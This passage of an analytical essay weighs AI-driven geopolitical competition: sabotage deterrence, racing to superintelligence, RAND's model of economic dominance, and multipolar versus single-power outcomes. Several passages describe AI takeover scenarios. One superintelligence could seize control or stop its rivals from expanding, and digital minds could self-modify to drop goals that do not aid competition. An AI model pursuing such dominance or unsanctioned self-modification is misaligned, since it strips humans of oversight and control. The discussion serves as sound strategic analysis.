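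Secret sabotage also makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's strength. A state that doesn't know its systems are compromised may enter a confrontation it would otherwise avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often have unpredictable results, which helps hide an attack. This unpredictability could also lead a state to blame its rival for an ordinary failure. They recommend that states explain in advance what they would attack and why, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish a bid for dominance from everyday AI services.

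Whether the threat of sabotage is worth making depends on how often sabotage leads to war. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance of sabotage, that each act of sabotage has a 5 percent chance of starting a war, and that a war would destroy half of the future's value. Over 20 years, the expected loss from war is about 5 percent. If the threat also raised the chance of avoiding an AI disaster from 70 to 80 percent, the rivals would keep 76 percent of the future's value on average instead of 70. But if each act of sabotage had a 30 percent chance of starting a war, they would keep only 62 percent and would do better without the threat.

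### Reducing the number of rivals to one

In the basic contest formula, going from ten rivals to two cuts D from 90 to 50 percent, and D is zero for a single power because it has no one to compete with. If two powers would otherwise divide the world forever and a tenth of all resources is contestable, uniting them would save half of that tenth, or 5 percent of all resources.

Two powers that compete to become the only one are fighting over everything, including resources neither could take from the other while power was divided. They can't spend resources they don't yet have, so most of the distant future would survive even an all-out arms race, but it might not survive war or haste. If the struggle added more than about a 5 percent chance of complete disaster, it would lose more expected value than ending the rivalry would save. With ten powers and 90 percent of resources contestable, permanent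 division would waste 81 percent of all resources, so a much riskier struggle could be worthwhile.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence would be very risky when it seems most necessary. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would require a sudden leap in ability and some way to overcome nuclear deterrence. But rivals who expect such a leap have strong reasons to attack before it happens. A faster leap also leaves the system's makers less time to learn how to control it. And whoever commanded a system able to defeat foreign armies might also be able to overthrow their own government.

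A racing state could avoid attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then it wouldn't need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be difficult at the necessary scale. Otherwise, it could avoid attack only if its rivals believed they might win, and then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. A state with an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the three dangers would get past all of them only 51 percent of the time.

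### Could one rival pull ahead anyway?

A single power might also emerge without a war. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two economies, one of which starts with an early lead in AI. Better AI is used more widely, which produces experience that improves it further, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and imitation help the follower catch up. If the effects that favour the leader are stronger, the gap keeps growing and the follower can't close it.

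Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The economies were on course to converge in about a fifth of them. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years. These figures aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew the strength of the technological feedback evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values make a lead in AI quality grow by itself, and 96 percent of the simulations with a hundredfold gap used one of those values.

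The simulations are more informative about when a follower should act. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slowed the leader's research and its access to hardware, starting when the leader was five times richer. Without self-reinforcing technology, the strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. With such technology, it succeeded in only 12 percent, rising to about 25 percent if the follower acted much earlier. Earlier action generally achieved more than harsher action later. Waiting for proof that one power is becoming dominant could therefore leave the others with no good options, although acting early means taking hostile measures against a lead that might have faded by itself.

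A large economic lead also doesn't guarantee control. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than that suggests. The RAND model leaves out alliances as well.

Millidge expects many AIs instead of one, largely because weaker AIs could ally against a leader. A leading AI might defeat any single rival but not several at once. He compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where human players join forces against the leader because they see that its advantages will compound, and often end up in two evenly matched blocs. He also doubts that the leader would have time to get too far ahead for its rivals to stop. If training each new generation takes three to six months, an AI with a six-month lead can produce only one or two generations before its rivals reach the point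 where it started. He thinks the returns to self-improvement are probably diminishing as well, but he calls confident predictions foolhardy.

Millidge thinks the main benefit of having many AIs is the chance to learn from mistakes. The makers of an AI that will control everything must get its goals right on the first attempt, but if many AIs will share power, better systems can follow a flawed early one. A company that comes second in the race also loses some customers instead of everything. He grants that competition could still erode human values.

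If he is right that a small lead is hard to turn into total control, people who fear a single power have a reason to race even if they can't win, because staying close behind denies the leader the time it needs. But in the race models, staying close also makes everyone cut corners. Power can also become concentrated without anyone being destroyed. If one AI could stop its rivals from launching spacecraft, it would eventually own almost everything, even if it left them undisturbed on Earth.

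### What several powers could do better

The contest formulas count the losses from rivalry but not the benefits of dividing power, so by their measure having fewer rivals is always better. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one of them takes over, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many of them share power, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may gain further influence by joining coalitions.

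For someone who values resources in direct proportion to their amount, a certain tenth of the future's resources is worth the same as a 10 percent chance of getting them all, and any loss from conflict makes the certain tenth worth less. The argument for several powers is stronger if people could live very well on a small share. If value grows with the square root of resources, and having them all is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.10 and the certain tenth 0.32, or 0.27 if conflict uses up a quarter of all resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several powers, but warn that endless AI warfare could kill human bystanders.

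Division also limits the damage a bad ruler can do. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide dictatorship could be unusually stable, because its elite would never see a better system elsewhere and the regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone. In a divided world, people can compare governments and sometimes escape a bad one. One state's terrible mistake also doesn't necessarily affect everybody.

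Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many people should hold power if the aim is to get close to the best possible future. Its central model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use most of the universe for what is truly best. "Rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible. Most people are "easygoers", who mainly care about what happens nearby. Because easygoers will give up distant galaxies for little in return, a few bodhisattvas can gain a large share of the universe by voluntary trade, without persuading anyone to agree with them.

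Let p be the proportion of bodhisattvas and q the proportion of rivals. If there is at least one of either, bodhisattvas get p/(p + q) of the resources on average. More powerholders improve the odds of having one at all, so with N of them the expected share of the best possible value is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The model then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the total value to zero, for instance by setting off vacuum decay. Forethought guesses that they make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 a rival:

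| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | If one person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

A larger group can also more easily fund things that everybody values a little. If each person values a unit spent on a shared goal at a thousandth of a unit spent on a private one, a joint fund is worthwhile only with at least 1,000 contributors. Forethought expects this benefit to keep growing up to about a million people. Equals who disagree could also improve each powerholder's thinking, and most of that gain comes from the first 10 to 100. Combining these effects, Forethought arrives at an optimum of 10,000 to 1 million powerholders.

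Forethought calls the result very sensitive to guesses. Its estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one in four people to one in a million. The model also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do, but a group that seized power together would be more alike. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could destroy everything, and suspects that the true optimum is higher than its models suggest. Its measure of value also differs from resources saved by the competitors' own standards, because it counts a galaxy held by a rival as lost.

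Ten thousand people can share power without competing as ten thousand separate parties. As independent contestants in Tullock's raffle, they would waste nearly the whole prize, but they could instead vote in one government or own shares in two. Most of the benefits Forethought describes depend on having many values represented, while the losses from a contest depend on how many parties can arm or race separately. A world with a few powers, each answerable to many different people, could have much of the benefit with smaller losses.

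### Competition that nobody can stop

Assadi worries less about waste than about where lasting competition would lead. In what he calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone else had to move away, die out or start farming.

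AI could speed up this kind of change. Digital minds might copy and modify themselves to become better workers and lose any goals that don't help them compete. People now have wealth to spare for things that bring no competitive advantage, but Assadi suggests this could be temporary if growth stops and the population keeps rising.

Three things could prevent competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements between independent powers, or a defence so good that each power can safely ignore the others. Assadi argues that it is hard to see what else could. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that no world government forms, a 50 percent chance that agreements are too weak if none does, and a 50 percent chance that defence is too weak if both of those fail. Multiplying the three gives at least a 17.5 percent chance that competition decides the future. Dismissing that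 possibility requires being very confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist.

Readable code and binding commitments could make such agreements easier for advanced AIs. Assadi isn't convinced that they would make coordination almost perfect, because technology may help deception as much as openness.

Assadi doesn't claim that an evolutionary future would be bad. Evolution has already produced much that people value, though it would be a strange coincidence if what competed best were also what was best. He also doesn't recommend a world government, which could become a tyranny and might not last long enough, since even a million years of unity would be brief compared with the time that could follow. He suggests that agreements between separate powers may be more promising, but warns that a deliberate attempt to stop competition may not achieve much if competition has shaped history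 more than deliberate decisions have.
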